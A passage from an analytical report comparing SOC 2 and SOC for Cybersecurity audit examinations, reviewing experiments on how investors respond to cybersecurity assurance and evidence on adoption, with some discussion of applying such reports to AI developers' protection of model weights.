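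Commitments to customers appear in contracts, service agreements and public statements such as privacy notices. The drug company may have promised hospitals to encrypt their patients' records, but it has little reason to promise them to protect its own formulas. Even if the formulas were on the same servers as the prescription service, the auditor might not have to judge whether the controls were strong enough to protect them. Management could add protecting the formulas to the system requirements, which may include the company's other objectives for the system, but SOC 2 doesn't oblige it to.

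An organization bases its cybersecurity objectives on its own needs. The AICPA's examples are a telecommunications company that aims to keep critical infrastructure running and an online dating company that aims to protect its customers' personal information. This makes SOC for Cybersecurity a better starting point for assets that matter mainly to the company or the public, provided management includes them in the objectives.

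SOC 2 is also stricter in some respects about past incidents. A SOC 2 description must include any incident that resulted from badly designed or ineffective controls, or that otherwise caused a significant failure to meet the company's commitments. DC6, the incident rule in SOC for Cybersecurity, covers only incidents that caused significant impairment. The SOC 2 guidance also discusses a breach that happened six months before the period began and that the company had still not fully repaired. Management would probably need to disclose it, whereas DC6 lets a company leave out a breach it identified before the 12-month window.

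### Who is responsible for a supplier's controls

Most companies rely on others for part of their security. A cloud provider may guard the buildings, maintain the servers and operate the software that separates one customer's data from another's. SOC 2 calls such a supplier a subservice organization if the company needs the supplier's controls to meet its own commitments. Management can deal with it in two ways:

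- Under the inclusive method, the description covers the relevant parts of the supplier's system, and the auditor examines the supplier's controls along with the company's own.
- Under the carve-out method, management leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. The description must still explain what the supplier does, which of the trust services criteria depend on it, and what types of control the company assumes it has.

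A company with several suppliers can use a different method for each. If it carves out a supplier, the description must still include the controls that the company uses to monitor that supplier, but the auditor's opinion on the company then depends partly on controls that the auditor has not tested. Under either method, management should consider disclosing known incidents at the supplier.

The software company SoftwareOne used a carve-out in its public SOC 3 report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 3)* (2025). Management's assertion excludes the controls of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, which host the company's services. Management asserts that SoftwareOne's own controls were effective, assuming these suppliers applied theirs throughout the year.

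SOC for Cybersecurity has no carve-out for controls that third parties perform. The AICPA made management responsible for all the controls in the program, whoever performs them, and the description must address them all. A drug company that keeps its formulas with a cloud provider can't exclude the provider's controls and claim success for the rest.

This raises a practical problem, because an auditor working for one customer is unlikely to get permission to test a large cloud provider's data centers. Schellman's *SOC for Cyber*, a guide from a firm that performs these examinations, describes the usual solution. The auditor must conclude whether the company monitors its suppliers effectively enough to achieve the cybersecurity objectives, but doesn't have to visit AWS. Schellman compared this with ISO 27001, under which the auditor confirms that the company has processes for managing its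 suppliers.

The Center for Audit Quality similarly said that if a security provider's work is material to the objectives, management should summarize the provider's controls in the description and have a reasonable basis for relying on them. That basis can be the company's own monitoring or a SOC 2 report on the provider. The SOC 2 criteria list other ways to monitor a supplier, including tests by the company's internal auditors, regular meetings, site visits and reviews of complaints from other customers. For a very large provider, the SOC 2 report is likely to be the main evidence about what happens inside its data centers.

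An auditor who relies on such a report has several things to check:

- The report may not cover the particular service that the company uses, or may end months before the company's own period does.
- The provider may have carved out its own suppliers.
- The report normally covers the commitments that the provider makes to most of its customers. A company that has negotiated special protection, such as a separate group of servers, may need more evidence about that arrangement.
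- The provider's controls may depend on the customer's. Under one of the trust services criteria, a provider removes the access of users who are no longer authorized, but it may rely on the customer to say who they are. If the customer's list includes the wrong people, the provider has still met the criterion.

The last check is the easiest to do thoroughly because the evidence is at the drug company. The auditor can test who there can change the cloud settings, whether anyone reviews the access lists, and whether someone read the provider's SOC 2 report and followed up on its exceptions.

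The evidence about a cloud provider may be much the same in SOC 2 and SOC for Cybersecurity examinations, but the conclusions differ. A SOC 2 auditor can give a clean opinion that assumes the provider did its part. In SOC for Cybersecurity, management has to assert that the controls, including those the provider performs, achieved the company's cybersecurity objectives. If the provider's SOC 2 report showed a serious weakness and the company ignored it, management could not exclude the problem from the examination.

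### Who may read the report

Management and the auditor agree on who the readers of a SOC 2 report will be. The AICPA's list of possible readers includes customers, prospective customers, business partners exposed to risks from the system, accountants working for any of these, and regulators with enough knowledge, but not investors or members of the public. The AICPA expects readers to understand, among other things, how the system interacts with other organizations, which controls customers and suppliers must operate, and the limits of internal control.

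A SOC for Cybersecurity report is suitable for general use, but the AICPA noted in a footnote that auditors may restrict their reports to specified parties. CPA Canada also described the report as available in either form. To restrict it, the auditor adds a paragraph that identifies the intended readers and warns that the report is not for anyone else.

Under AT-C section 205, the auditor must restrict the report if the criteria are suitable for only a limited number of parties or available only to them. For example, a bank might ask a supplier to undergo the examination using the bank's own confidential security standard. The AICPA's criteria and the NIST framework don't trigger this requirement, because anyone can read them.

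A company that wants to publish its SOC for Cybersecurity report should settle with the auditor, before the work begins, whether the report will be restricted. A restricted report would reach fewer readers and still lack the main advantage of SOC 2, because SOC for Cybersecurity reports do not normally include the auditor's tests and results.

### Why the public report leaves out the tests and results

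In the earlier example, a company left two former employees' accounts open for a week. A customer reading its SOC 2 Type 2 report could see the rule, the auditor's test and the two exceptions. Someone reading a SOC for Cybersecurity report on the same company would see a general account of how it manages access and, if the auditor considered the two cases immaterial, a clean opinion.

One reason for the difference is that general readers may misread the results. The AICPA warned that people without enough knowledge of the service and the system "are likely to misunderstand" a SOC 2 report. A newspaper might present the two open accounts as a security failure, even though another control had blocked both from reaching anything sensitive. A reader might also make the opposite mistake, taking reassurance from a long table of successful tests and overlooking the one exception, in which a former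 administrator had access to everything.

The other reason is that attackers could use a list of failed controls to decide where to attack first. The AICPA applies the same caution to SOC 2 descriptions, even though only certain readers may see them.

These are good reasons to withhold the full table of tests, but weaker reasons to withhold all information about the results. An auditor could state how many controls it tested, how many had exceptions, and whether any exceptions concerned the company's most sensitive information. This would be of little use to an attacker. The figures would need some explanation, since a company could improve its totals by splitting one control into ten trivial ones. But readers of financial statements also have to interpret figures that depend on management's choices.

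Without such a summary, the public can't distinguish a company that passed comfortably from one that barely passed, because both would receive the same clean opinion. A large customer with a SOC 2 report can read the exceptions, ask the company about them, and disagree with the auditor about which ones matter.

A company can commission both a SOC 2 and a SOC for Cybersecurity examination and give each report to the readers it suits. Schellman said the two are not interchangeable, but that adding SOC for Cybersecurity to an existing SOC 2 examination could cost less than doing it separately because some of the work overlaps. Schellman sells both services, so it has an interest in recommending the combination, but the work does overlap where the examinations use the same criteria and cover the same systems.

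### What SOC for Cybersecurity adds to a SOC 3 report

A company that wants to publish an auditor's opinion on its security can already use SOC 3. A SOC 3 report has an advantage over a design-only SOC for Cybersecurity report because it always includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively.

SoftwareOne's SOC 3 report shows how much a company can publish in this form. The 39-page report covers the year to March 31, 2025, and has sections on the company's governance, staff training, policies, service commitments and cloud infrastructure. It also names the products the company uses to filter email, monitor security events and manage privileged accounts, which is more detail than a SOC for Cybersecurity description must contain.

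The document's length does not indicate how much of it the auditor's opinion covers. SoftwareOne has about 9,000 employees and operates in 90 countries, but the report covers only its Cyber Security Practice. The cover page lists security, availability and confidentiality, but the auditor's scope paragraph applies only the security criteria. The auditor concluded that the controls were effective, but gave no opinion on whether the long description of the company's systems is complete and accurate.

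SOC for Cybersecurity requires that second opinion, so a company can't cover only the topics that make it look good. Readers of a SOC 3 report mostly have to trust management on matters such as board oversight and past incidents.

The remaining advantages depend on the scope and objectives that management chooses. An entity-wide examination would cover parts of the business that a SOC 3 report on one service leaves out, and would measure them against broader objectives than promises to customers. If the drug company narrowed its SOC for Cybersecurity examination to the prescription service and set objectives that only repeated its promises to hospitals, most of this benefit would disappear. Compared with a SOC 3 report on the same service, the public would still gain an audited description and an opinion that management could not limit by carving out the cloud provider.

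## Experiments on how investors respond to the report

An audited description and an opinion on a whole cybersecurity program help the public only if readers notice them. Accounting researchers have tested this mainly on investors, whose reactions are fairly easy to measure by asking how attractive they find a company's shares. Few companies appear to have published a SOC for Cybersecurity report, so researchers have used fictional companies instead of studying share prices.

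In a typical experiment, every participant reads the same short account of a company, except for one or two details. One group might read that an accounting firm examined the company's cybersecurity program, while another reads nothing about an examination. The researchers assign people to groups at random, so if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is probably the cause. Many of the studies have a 2×2 design, in which two details each take two values, making four groups. This lets the researchers test whether one detail changes the effect of the other, such as whether an examination has a larger effect after an attack.

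Most participants are nonprofessional investors, meaning people who invest their own money, or students standing in for them.

### Why an independent opinion might persuade investors

Researchers often explain the expected effect with signaling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. A company knows much more about its security than investors do, and can narrow the gap by voluntarily doing something that reveals how good its security is. Gauch and Quick (2025), in *Assure or Insure Cyber Risk?*, treated paying for assurance and disclosing the results as such a signal.

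A signal is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for a weak company to send than for a strong one. In Spence's original example, employers can learn something about job applicants from their education if able students find it easier to earn a degree. Similarly, a company with good controls can expect to get a clean opinion for little more than the auditor's fee, while one with poor controls would have to fix them first or risk an adverse opinion.

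SOC for Cybersecurity is a weaker signal than this comparison suggests, because management can set modest objectives and keep an unfavorable report private.

Two other theories predict that assurance will help. Under source credibility theory, people give more weight to information from a source they consider expert and trustworthy, which may favor an outside auditor over management. Under the insurance hypothesis, which Wanda Wallace proposed in 1980, managers who are sued can point to the examination as evidence that they took care, and auditors have a reason to work carefully because they could be sued too.

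Gauch and Quick also gave reasons to expect no effect. Assurance can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out, so investors may still see a high risk. Investors also rarely come across this kind of assurance and may not know how to interpret it.

### Companies with no recent attack

Gauch and Quick ran their own experiment about a company with no recent incident. They tested assurance under ISO 27001, not the AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, so the result applies to that examination only by analogy.

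In December 2022, the researchers used Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to recruit 200 people in the UK who had invested in shares. Each person read an extract from the annual report of BestProducts AG, a fictional German online retailer with more than 38 million active customers. The extract had four versions, in which the company had an audit firm's assurance and certification under ISO 27001, insurance against losses of up to €100 million from cyberattacks, both, or neither. Participants rated how attractive the investment was and how likely they were to buy the shares, on scales from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The researchers averaged the two answers to measure willingness to invest.

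The average was 5.43 with assurance and 4.59 without it. Assurance accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.11), which is a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. The figure for insurance was half as large. Participants also rated the company's cyber risk on the same seven-point scale:

| What the company had | Willingness to invest | Perceived cyber risk |
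|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Insurance only | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Assurance only | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5.6 | 2.6 |

A further analysis suggested that assurance made people more willing to invest only by making the company seem less risky.

It is less clear that the auditor's involvement caused the change. Every extract included a chart on which the company rated the likelihood and financial impact of its own cyber risks, and the chart showed lower risk when the company had assurance. The assured company also stated that it based its security on recognized standards such as ISO 27001, while the other did not. Participants may have reacted to the chart or the statement. Gauch and Quick acknowledged that they couldn't rule out an effect from the charts, but pointed out that the participants in the final sample had correctly noticed whether the company had assurance. Participants could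 have noticed the assurance, however, without basing their ratings on it.

Gauch and Quick excluded half of their original 200 participants, eight for reading too fast and 92 for answering a simple question about the case incorrectly. The results were much the same with everyone included. Of the 92, 72 were wrong about whether the company had cybersecurity assurance at all. If more than a third of readers can make this mistake about a short extract, investors could easily overlook an auditor's opinion in a full annual report.

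In Huang and Murthy's *The impact of cybersecurity risk management strategy disclosure on investors' judgments* (2024), participants read about a company that assessed its own security, assessed it using the NIST framework, hired a third party to examine it, or bought insurance. Participants were significantly more willing to invest when the company bought insurance than when it hired a third party. Gauch and Quick, however, found no significant difference between having only insurance and having only assurance.

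Shareholders have reason to prefer insurance, because a payout would cover part of the loss. But a payout would do little for the public if thieves took a dangerous AI model, since the thieves would still have the weights. A disclosure can therefore attract investors without giving anyone else much protection.

In *Investors' perceptions of the cybersecurity risk management reporting framework*, Yang, Lau and Gan (2020) asked 194 nonprofessional investors directly about the AICPA's framework, in a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They adapted a model that researchers use to explain why people adopt new technology. Investors who saw more benefit in the framework also expressed a stronger intention to invest. Perceived benefits and intention to invest were both higher among people who knew more about cybersecurity or thought better of the information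 that companies already provide. Trust explained part of the link between these two factors and perceived benefits.

This survey wasn't an experiment, so it can't show that publishing a report would change anyone's decision. People who are enthusiastic about investing may rate both the framework and the shares highly. The survey does suggest that some small investors like the idea of the framework once someone explains it to them.

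### Companies that have suffered an attack

Assurance seems to matter more after a company has disclosed an attack. In *How disclosing a prior cyberattack influences the efficacy of cybersecurity risk management*, Frank, Grenier and Pyzoha (2019) used a 4×2 design with nonprofessional investors from Mechanical Turk. The company either had or had not disclosed a previous cyberattack. It gave investors no information about its cybersecurity controls, management's own assessment of them, independent assurance, or both.

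Assurance made the company a more attractive investment, and the effect was larger if the company had disclosed an attack. *Implications of Enhanced Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting and Independent Assurance* (Frank, Grenier and colleagues, 2023), a later summary of the experiment, attributed this difference to investors' trust in management. Investors were less likely to question management's own disclosures when the company had reported no attack, so those disclosures were enough to make the shares more attractive. After an attack, investors had more reason to doubt management, which made independent confirmation more valuable.

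This may help explain Gauch and Quick's result. The company without assurance in their experiment did not claim to follow a recognized standard, so some of the benefit they attributed to assurance could have come from management's statement alone. It also suggests that an AI developer with no publicly known theft could reassure investors with its own account of its security, and so would have less financial reason to pay for an examination.

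Another experiment supports the idea that disclosure can work without an auditor if the company itself has not been breached. NC State's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* describes how Andrea Seaton Kelton and Robin Pennington asked 120 nonprofessional investors to rate a company three times: before any bad news, after news of a breach at another company in the same industry, and then after a news release from the company itself. Some participants read about the company's cybersecurity risk management program before the news of the breach, in the company's later release, or both.

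A rival's breach made the company less attractive to participants on average, although some saw the breach as an advantage for it. Its appeal fell least when it described its security program both before and after the breach. Similarly, a theft at one AI developer may worry investors in the others, and may do less harm to those that had already described their security publicly.

*Investors' Judgment and Decisions after a Cybersecurity Breach* (Navarro and Sutton, 2018), an early version of a paper published in 2024, looked at companies that obtained assurance before being breached. All participants read that the company had a cybersecurity program that was in place and operating effectively. Some also read that auditors had given the program a clean opinion. This is a better test of what an auditor adds than Gauch and Quick's because the groups differed in whether auditors had backed management's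 claim.

The participants were US nonprofessional investors recruited through Mechanical Turk. After learning of the breach, they put a value on the company's shares and rated its managers' competence and trustworthiness. They valued the shares more highly if the company had assurance, partly because they thought better of its managers, even though the clean opinion had not prevented a breach.

Navarro and Sutton also varied the industry norm, telling participants either that companies like this one were expected to obtain assurance or that they were not. Investors gave extra credit to a company that obtained assurance when it wasn't expected to, and were especially critical of a company that went without it when assurance was the norm. In an industry where the examination is rare, the first companies to have one could therefore gain the most, while the others would face little criticism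 until it became common.

Industry norms influenced only participants who thought that accountants had strong expertise in cybersecurity. Assurance directly affected share values only among participants who saw a large benefit in it as a form of insurance. An examination of an AI developer might have less effect on investors who doubt that accountants can judge defenses around model weights.

*Three Studies on Cybersecurity Disclosure and Assurance* (Navarro Velez, 2019), a dissertation, includes this experiment and another on companies that are slow to disclose a breach. Investors valued a company more highly and considered its managers more credible if it disclosed the breach promptly, and assurance improved both judgments further. The AICPA and KPMG, which have an interest in the demand for assurance, supported Navarro Velez financially during the doctoral program.

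### An experiment in which the report did not help

In *Talk too much?*, Cheng, Hsu and Wang (2022) got much less favorable results with disclosures based on the AICPA's framework. Nonprofessional investors were less likely to invest in a breached company that published the risk management report alone. Adding an independent assurance report did not reduce the harm from news of the breach.

The result for the report alone is the easier one to reconcile with the other experiments. Frank and colleagues found that management's disclosures were less persuasive after an attack because investors questioned their reliability. A long account of careful policies could even worsen investors' reaction, by reminding them of the breach or making management seem to have exaggerated. Kelton and Pennington's favorable result for disclosure doesn't contradict this, because the breach in their experiment was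 at another company.

Cheng and colleagues' result for assurance appears to conflict with Navarro and Sutton's, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Navarro and Sutton compared breached companies that had assurance with breached companies that didn't. Cheng and colleagues considered whether assurance reduced the impact of the breach. Suppose investors rate an unassured company 5 before a breach and 3 afterward, and an assured company 6 before and 4 afterward. The assured company is rated higher after the breach, as in Navarro and Sutton's study, but both ratings fall by two points, so assurance has not reduced the breach's impact.

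This explanation doesn't account for the experiment by Frank and colleagues, who found that assurance helped attacked companies more than others. Timing may explain their result. The attack came before the opinion, so investors could take a clean opinion as evidence that the company had since repaired its controls. If a breach comes after the opinion, investors may conclude that the auditor missed something. An experiment could test this by giving every participant the same breach and the same opinion but varying which came first.

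On present evidence, a company that has suffered a breach shouldn't expect an auditor's opinion to undo the damage. The opinion may still leave the company better off than a similar company without one. Publishing the description without the opinion is riskier than publishing both.

### Who does the work and how thorough it is

A company can hire its financial auditor or a different firm to examine its cybersecurity program. The financial auditor already knows the business, so it may do better work. But the extra fees could make the auditor reluctant to upset management, which would also be a problem for the financial audit.

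Perols and Murthy (2021), in *The impact of cybersecurity risk management examinations and cybersecurity incidents*, used graduate business students in place of investors to test whether it matters if a company's financial auditor or a separate firm performs the examination. Some participants then learned of a later incident. The American Accounting Association's summary of the study reports that using the same firm for both the audit and the examination at first made the auditor seem more competent. An incident reversed this effect and increased concern about the auditor's independence, and participants became less willing to invest.

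The experiment is about how independent the auditor appears, which can differ from how independent the auditor is. It still gives a company a practical reason to hire a firm other than its financial auditor, because the benefit of using the financial auditor disappears after an incident, when the company most needs readers to believe the report.

*The Impact of Assurance Quality and Level on Cybersecurity Risk Management Program* (Badawy, 2021) reports a 2×2 experiment with 64 MBA and other postgraduate students in Egypt. The experiment varied whether the assurance came from a Big 4 accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) or a smaller one, and whether it was reasonable assurance or the limited assurance that a review provides. Participants were more willing to invest, and valued the shares more highly, if the assurance came from a Big 4 firm or if it was reasonable assurance.

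Badawy found no significant difference between limited assurance from a Big 4 firm and reasonable assurance from a smaller one. Readers may have trusted the well-known firm enough to make up for its less thorough work. But with 64 people in four groups, the experiment had only about 16 in each, too few to detect anything but a large difference. One report may still have been more persuasive than the other.

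Gauch and Quick found no sign that the type of assurance provider mattered. In a second experiment, with 68 UK investors, they compared an audit firm with a technical control board, a type of German organization that inspects products and data security. Average willingness to invest was 5.18 for the audit firm and 5.16 for the control board. Participants considered the audit firm slightly more competent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gauch and Quick had earlier tested assurance on a company's general risk management with German bankers, and found that it made them more likely to grant a loan or recommend the shares. Neither the provider nor the level of assurance seemed to affect the bankers' answers.

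These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone who thinks a specialist security firm would judge an AI developer better than an accounting firm would, because small investors might accept either. The results also suggest that many readers respond to the existence of a certificate without asking what kind of work it is based on.

*The impact of the type of cybersecurity assurance service and cybersecurity incidents* (Perols, 2024) compared a broader assurance service with a narrower one, again with students. The 2×2 design varied how comprehensive the assurance was and whether the company had already had an incident, and a fifth group read about neither assurance nor an incident. According to Gauch and Quick's review, any assurance was useful to the participants, but more comprehensive assurance increased their willingness to invest only if an incident had already occurred.

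This is the closest any of the experiments comes to comparing SOC for Cybersecurity with a narrower report such as SOC 2. A developer that paid for the broader examination might see little extra reaction from investors until something went wrong. The broader examination could still give knowledgeable readers better information, but the developer would have less commercial reason to choose it.

The experiments by Perols and Murthy, by Badawy, and by Perols all relied on students. When Gauch and Quick repeated their own main experiment with business students, they found no significant effects and concluded that students may be poor substitutes for investors in Europe. If the same is true elsewhere, the auditor's identity and the breadth of the work could have larger or smaller effects on people who own shares.

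### Whether assurance protects directors

Directors have a personal reason to care about the examination, because shareholders sometimes sue them after a cyberattack. *Board liability for cyberattacks* (Frank, Grenier and Pyzoha, 2021) describes an experiment on how jurors would decide such a case. The experiment varied whether the company had suffered an earlier attack too small to be material, and whether it had then adopted the AICPA's reporting framework, with or without external assurance.

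Jurors were more likely to hold directors liable for an attack if the company had been attacked before. The researchers attributed this to counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge an outcome by imagining how it could have been avoided. After a first attack, people can easily imagine directors taking the warning seriously and preventing the next one. Directors who adopted the framework after the first attack reduced their risk of liability, especially if they also obtained assurance.

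Protection from lawsuits could be a stronger motive for buying the examination than a small increase in the share price, since directors help decide whether to commission it. But they could probably get much of that protection from an unpublished report, because their lawyers could present it at a trial. A board with this motive might therefore pay for the examination and not publish the report.

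The benefit in real lawsuits is also uncertain. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges decide shareholders' claims against directors without a jury. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* also notes that shareholders' lawyers may use a company's security disclosures against it. For example, if a company wrote that it reviewed access to its most valuable files every month, but a thief used an account that nobody had reviewed for a year, the published description would help the people suing.

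### How far the results apply to an AI developer

The experiments probably exaggerate how much attention investors would pay to a real report. Gauch and Quick paid participants £0.90, with a possible £0.30 bonus, to read a short extract and answer questions about it, which took less than seven minutes on average. The extract contained few facts besides the assurance, and the researchers acknowledged that real shareholders receive much more information. Participants also risked none of their own money.

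The accounting profession has been disappointed before after encouraging early research. In the late 1990s it introduced WebTrust, a seal that online shops could display after an accountant had examined them. Navarro and Sutton recount that early experiments found such seals made people more willing to buy, but later ones found this effect only in certain circumstances or not at all. Fewer companies signed up for WebTrust than the profession had expected. Accountants who had worked on it thought that companies doubted its value and could get cheaper seals from technology firms. A favorable rating in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that companies will find an examination worth buying.

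Evidence from real markets is also discouraging, although it concerns disclosure without assurance. University of Vaasa's *Companies disclose more cybersecurity markets remain indifferent* describes a study of 3,440 US public companies' annual reports for the first year in which a new SEC rule on cybersecurity disclosure applied in full. The companies disclosed new information about governance and risk management, but investors reacted little. They may have found the disclosures too general, or may already have known enough about the companies. An auditor's opinion could make the disclosures more credible, but it wouldn't make vague statements more precise.

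The experiments on cybersecurity assurance have mostly left out professional investors, who hold much of the money in the stock market. A Center for Audit Quality survey of 300 US institutional investors found strong interest in information about cybersecurity risk and in assurance beyond the financial statements, according to CFO Brew's *Audited financials aren't enough, survey finds* (2026). These investors were answering an organization that represents audit firms, and they may act differently when deciding what to buy.

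Investors could respond to a report's wording as well as to the auditor's conclusion. Monash University's *Watch that tone! How company disclosures on cyber incidents influence investor decisions* reports that the tone of a company's disclosure about a breach strongly affects how people receive it. In SOC for Cybersecurity, management writes the description, so two companies with the same controls and the same clean opinion could make different impressions.

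More fundamentally, the experiments measure only whether readers believe a report, not whether the company is safer. The companies were fictional, so nobody could check whether the ones with assurance suffered fewer thefts. If a report misled investors, a strong reaction to it would be a bad result.

None of the participants judged an AI developer. The online retailer in Gauch and Quick's study faced lost sales and leaks of customers' data, which an investor can weigh against its profits. The theft of model weights could also harm people who own no shares in the developer, and asking participants how willing they are to invest doesn't address what those people need to know.

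Researchers could test the report's value as public evidence more directly by giving members of the public two reports on the same AI developer, both with clean opinions. One report's objectives would include protecting the weights from foreign intelligence services, while the other's would mention only customer data and service outages. If readers rated the developer's protection of its weights equally in both cases, publishing the report would give them confidence without helping them tell good protection from bad.

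## Surveys and filings on how often it is used

Investors can respond to a SOC for Cybersecurity report only if a company commissions one and publishes it. It is difficult to count the companies that have done so, because the examination is voluntary and a company can keep the result private. Schoenfeld (2020) noted in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* that neither the SEC nor commercial data providers systematically collect SOC reports of any kind. The evidence on use is therefore indirect and comes from a survey of people who work with SOC reports, a study of SOC audits at large companies, and the security descriptions that US public companies file. None of these sources includes a count of SOC for Cybersecurity reports or the name of a company that has published one.

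### How practitioners rated demand

Makhija, in *SOC for Cybersecurity & SOC 2® for Service Organizations* (2021), asked practitioners how much demand they saw for each report and how useful they found it. Makhija, who taught at CamEd Business School in Cambodia, approached 140 people, and 106 answered, mostly in phone interviews. Of the rest, 19 didn't reply, 13 were uncomfortable sharing details and two said they knew too little. About a third of the respondents worked in Asia and another third in the Americas. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than 200 staff to more than 10,000.

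On a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), respondents rated demand for SOC 2 at 4.20 on average and demand for SOC for Cybersecurity at 1.21. Everyone rated demand for SOC 2 as at least medium. For SOC for Cybersecurity, 47 people chose "very low" and 24 said there was no demand. Only two chose "high".

The gap in usefulness was smaller, with SOC 2 scoring 3.92 and SOC for Cybersecurity 2.11. No respondents called SOC for Cybersecurity useless, although 21 had no opinion. Some evidently saw a use for the report even though almost nobody requested it.

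The averages by role were:

| Role | People | Demand: SOC 2 | Demand: SOC for Cybersecurity | Usefulness: SOC 2 | Usefulness: SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor managers | 15 | 4.53 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 1.80 |
| Auditors | 22 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 4.36 | 1.80 |
| Compliance professionals | 20 | 4.35 | 0.95 | 3.95 | 2.43 |
| Senior executives | 19 | 3.84 | 1.95 | 3.84 | 2.26 |
| Others | 30 | 3.90 | 0.92 | 3.37 | 2.29 |
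| Everyone | 106 | 4.20 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.11 |

Of the 22 auditors, seven saw no demand for SOC for Cybersecurity, ten saw very low demand, and none rated demand above medium. Their answers deserve particular weight because audit firms would earn the fees and so have a reason to be optimistic. Four years earlier, three accounting firms had told the Journal of Accountancy that they expected companies to adopt SOC for Cybersecurity widely.

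Senior executives were the least negative about demand, though their average rating was just below 2 ("low"). None of them said there was no demand, and both "high" ratings came from this group. This fits the AICPA's account that directors and senior managers had asked for the framework.

### What the survey can't show

Makhija surveyed a non-random sample of people at technology and outsourcing companies that supply SOC reports, financial companies that request them from vendors, and audit firms. The AICPA designed SOC 2 for these groups, so the comparison favored SOC 2. Makhija did not approach investors or members of the public, who might have more use for a general report on a whole company. The survey is good evidence that customers rarely ask their vendors for SOC for Cybersecurity, but it provides little evidence of how useful other readers would find it.

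The paper also contains an error in its usefulness ratings for SOC for Cybersecurity. One table has 18 "medium" and six "high" ratings, while the table behind the published average has 12 of each. Six ratings by vendor managers and auditors appear as "medium" in the first table and "high" in the second. The first table gives an overall average of 2.04 instead of 2.11, but both figures are far below the score for SOC 2, so the main result stands.

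Among respondents with an opinion on SOC for Cybersecurity, 70% said it was unclear whether a SOC 2 report alone would be enough. They reasoned that a company's cybersecurity risks and program already strongly affect its SOC 2 report. This doubt is sensible for a vendor manager, because a SOC 2 report already covers the system the customer uses.

Makhija's description shows how easily people confuse SOC for Cybersecurity with SOC 2. It divides SOC for Cybersecurity reports into Type 1 and Type 2, labels that belong to SOC 1 and SOC 2, and describes a Type 1 report as covering a "service organization's system". If Makhija explained the examination to respondents in the same terms, some of them may have been rating something very close to SOC 2.

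Respondents had few or no suggestions for improving SOC for Cybersecurity, whereas 46% wanted the AICPA to simplify SOC 2 reports. People usually have more complaints about documents they read regularly. However, Makhija reported that some organizations had started using SOC for Cybersecurity internally to assess their own programs, but did not say how many. This internal use may leave no public trace, so actual use is probably higher than published reports suggest.

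### SOC audits at the largest US companies

Schoenfeld tried to find out which companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US public companies, had received a SOC audit since the start of 2018. Schoenfeld first looked for a SOC report on each company's website and, if there was none, asked the company's investor relations department whether it had received "any type" of SOC audit. Every company answered. Schoenfeld also asked some companies whose reports had already been found, and all of them confirmed that they had one.

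Of the 500 companies, 146 (29%) had received a SOC audit. The figure includes audits of any scope, so it doesn't measure how many companies had their cybersecurity examined. A bank would count if one of its subsidiaries had a SOC 1 report on a single payment service, even if no auditor had looked at the rest of its network. Some companies wouldn't say which kind of report they had, so much of the analysis combines SOC 1 and SOC 2.

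Schoenfeld's list of report types contains only SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3, not SOC for Cybersecurity. A company with only a SOC for Cybersecurity report might have answered yes to the question about any type of SOC audit, but nobody could identify it from the results. If the companies understood that question to include SOC for Cybersecurity, the 354 that answered no didn't have it, so the share of the index that used it in that period could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

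The website search was conclusive for about 12% of the index, or roughly 60 companies. Most of the reports it found were presumably SOC 3, since SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports are restricted to certain readers. Dozens of large companies were therefore willing to publish an auditor's opinion on their controls in some form.

The companies with SOC audits were mostly those that handle other companies' data. 62% of information technology companies and 48% of finance companies had one, compared with only 11% in energy and 7% in materials. Schoenfeld also counted words such as "database" and "cloud platform" in annual reports. Companies in the top third for these words were 22 percentage points more likely to have a SOC audit than similar companies in the same industry. A mining company may have a lot to lose from an attack, but its customers don't give it their data, so they have little reason to ask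 for a report. A mining company can still get a SOC for Cybersecurity report, whereas SOC 2 is mainly for companies that provide services to others.

### What SOC audits cost and what companies get for the money

Companies with SOC audits paid their auditors an estimated $900,000 or so more a year in audit-related fees than comparable companies without them. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, this would pay for 3,000 hours of work. The estimate comes from comparing companies rather than averaging invoices, so it may include other work that companies with SOC audits tend to buy. It also isn't the price of SOC for Cybersecurity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that it spent $6.2 million on SOC audits in 2018.

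Schoenfeld's online summary, *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, treats the audit fees as a minimum estimate of the benefits, which Schoenfeld did not measure directly. This assumes that managers buy an audit only when it is worth more to the company than it costs. The likely benefit is business that the company would otherwise lose. Some customers won't entrust their data to a supplier without a SOC audit, and some may be unable to get a clean opinion on their own financial statements unless the supplier has one. This is evidence that SOC audits help companies sell their services, but Schoenfeld did not test whether they made theft less likely.

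Smaller companies buy these audits too. In the published version of the study, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (2024), Schoenfeld reported on a random sample of 50 information technology companies from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US public companies. About 65% had SOC audits, close to the share among the largest technology companies.

### The AICPA's offer to the SEC

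The SEC, which regulates the US stock markets, had a chance to create demand for SOC for Cybersecurity when it proposed new disclosure rules in March 2022. The AICPA replied in May with a letter offering its description criteria as a foundation for companies' disclosures. An appendix matched the criteria to the SEC's proposals item by item. The AICPA also suggested that the criteria could become the basis of a global reporting standard.

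In the letter, the AICPA did not ask the SEC to require an independent opinion. It said in a footnote that accountants or other independent assessors could ideally use the same criteria to provide assurance "if and when the market demands it". The AICPA had launched SOC for Cybersecurity for that purpose five years earlier, but named it only in another footnote. It gave SOC 2 its own section and cited rising demand as proof of SOC 2's value, whereas the "if and when" wording implies that the market did not yet demand SOC for Cybersecurity.

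### What the SEC required

The rule that the SEC (2023) adopted required public companies to describe in their annual reports:

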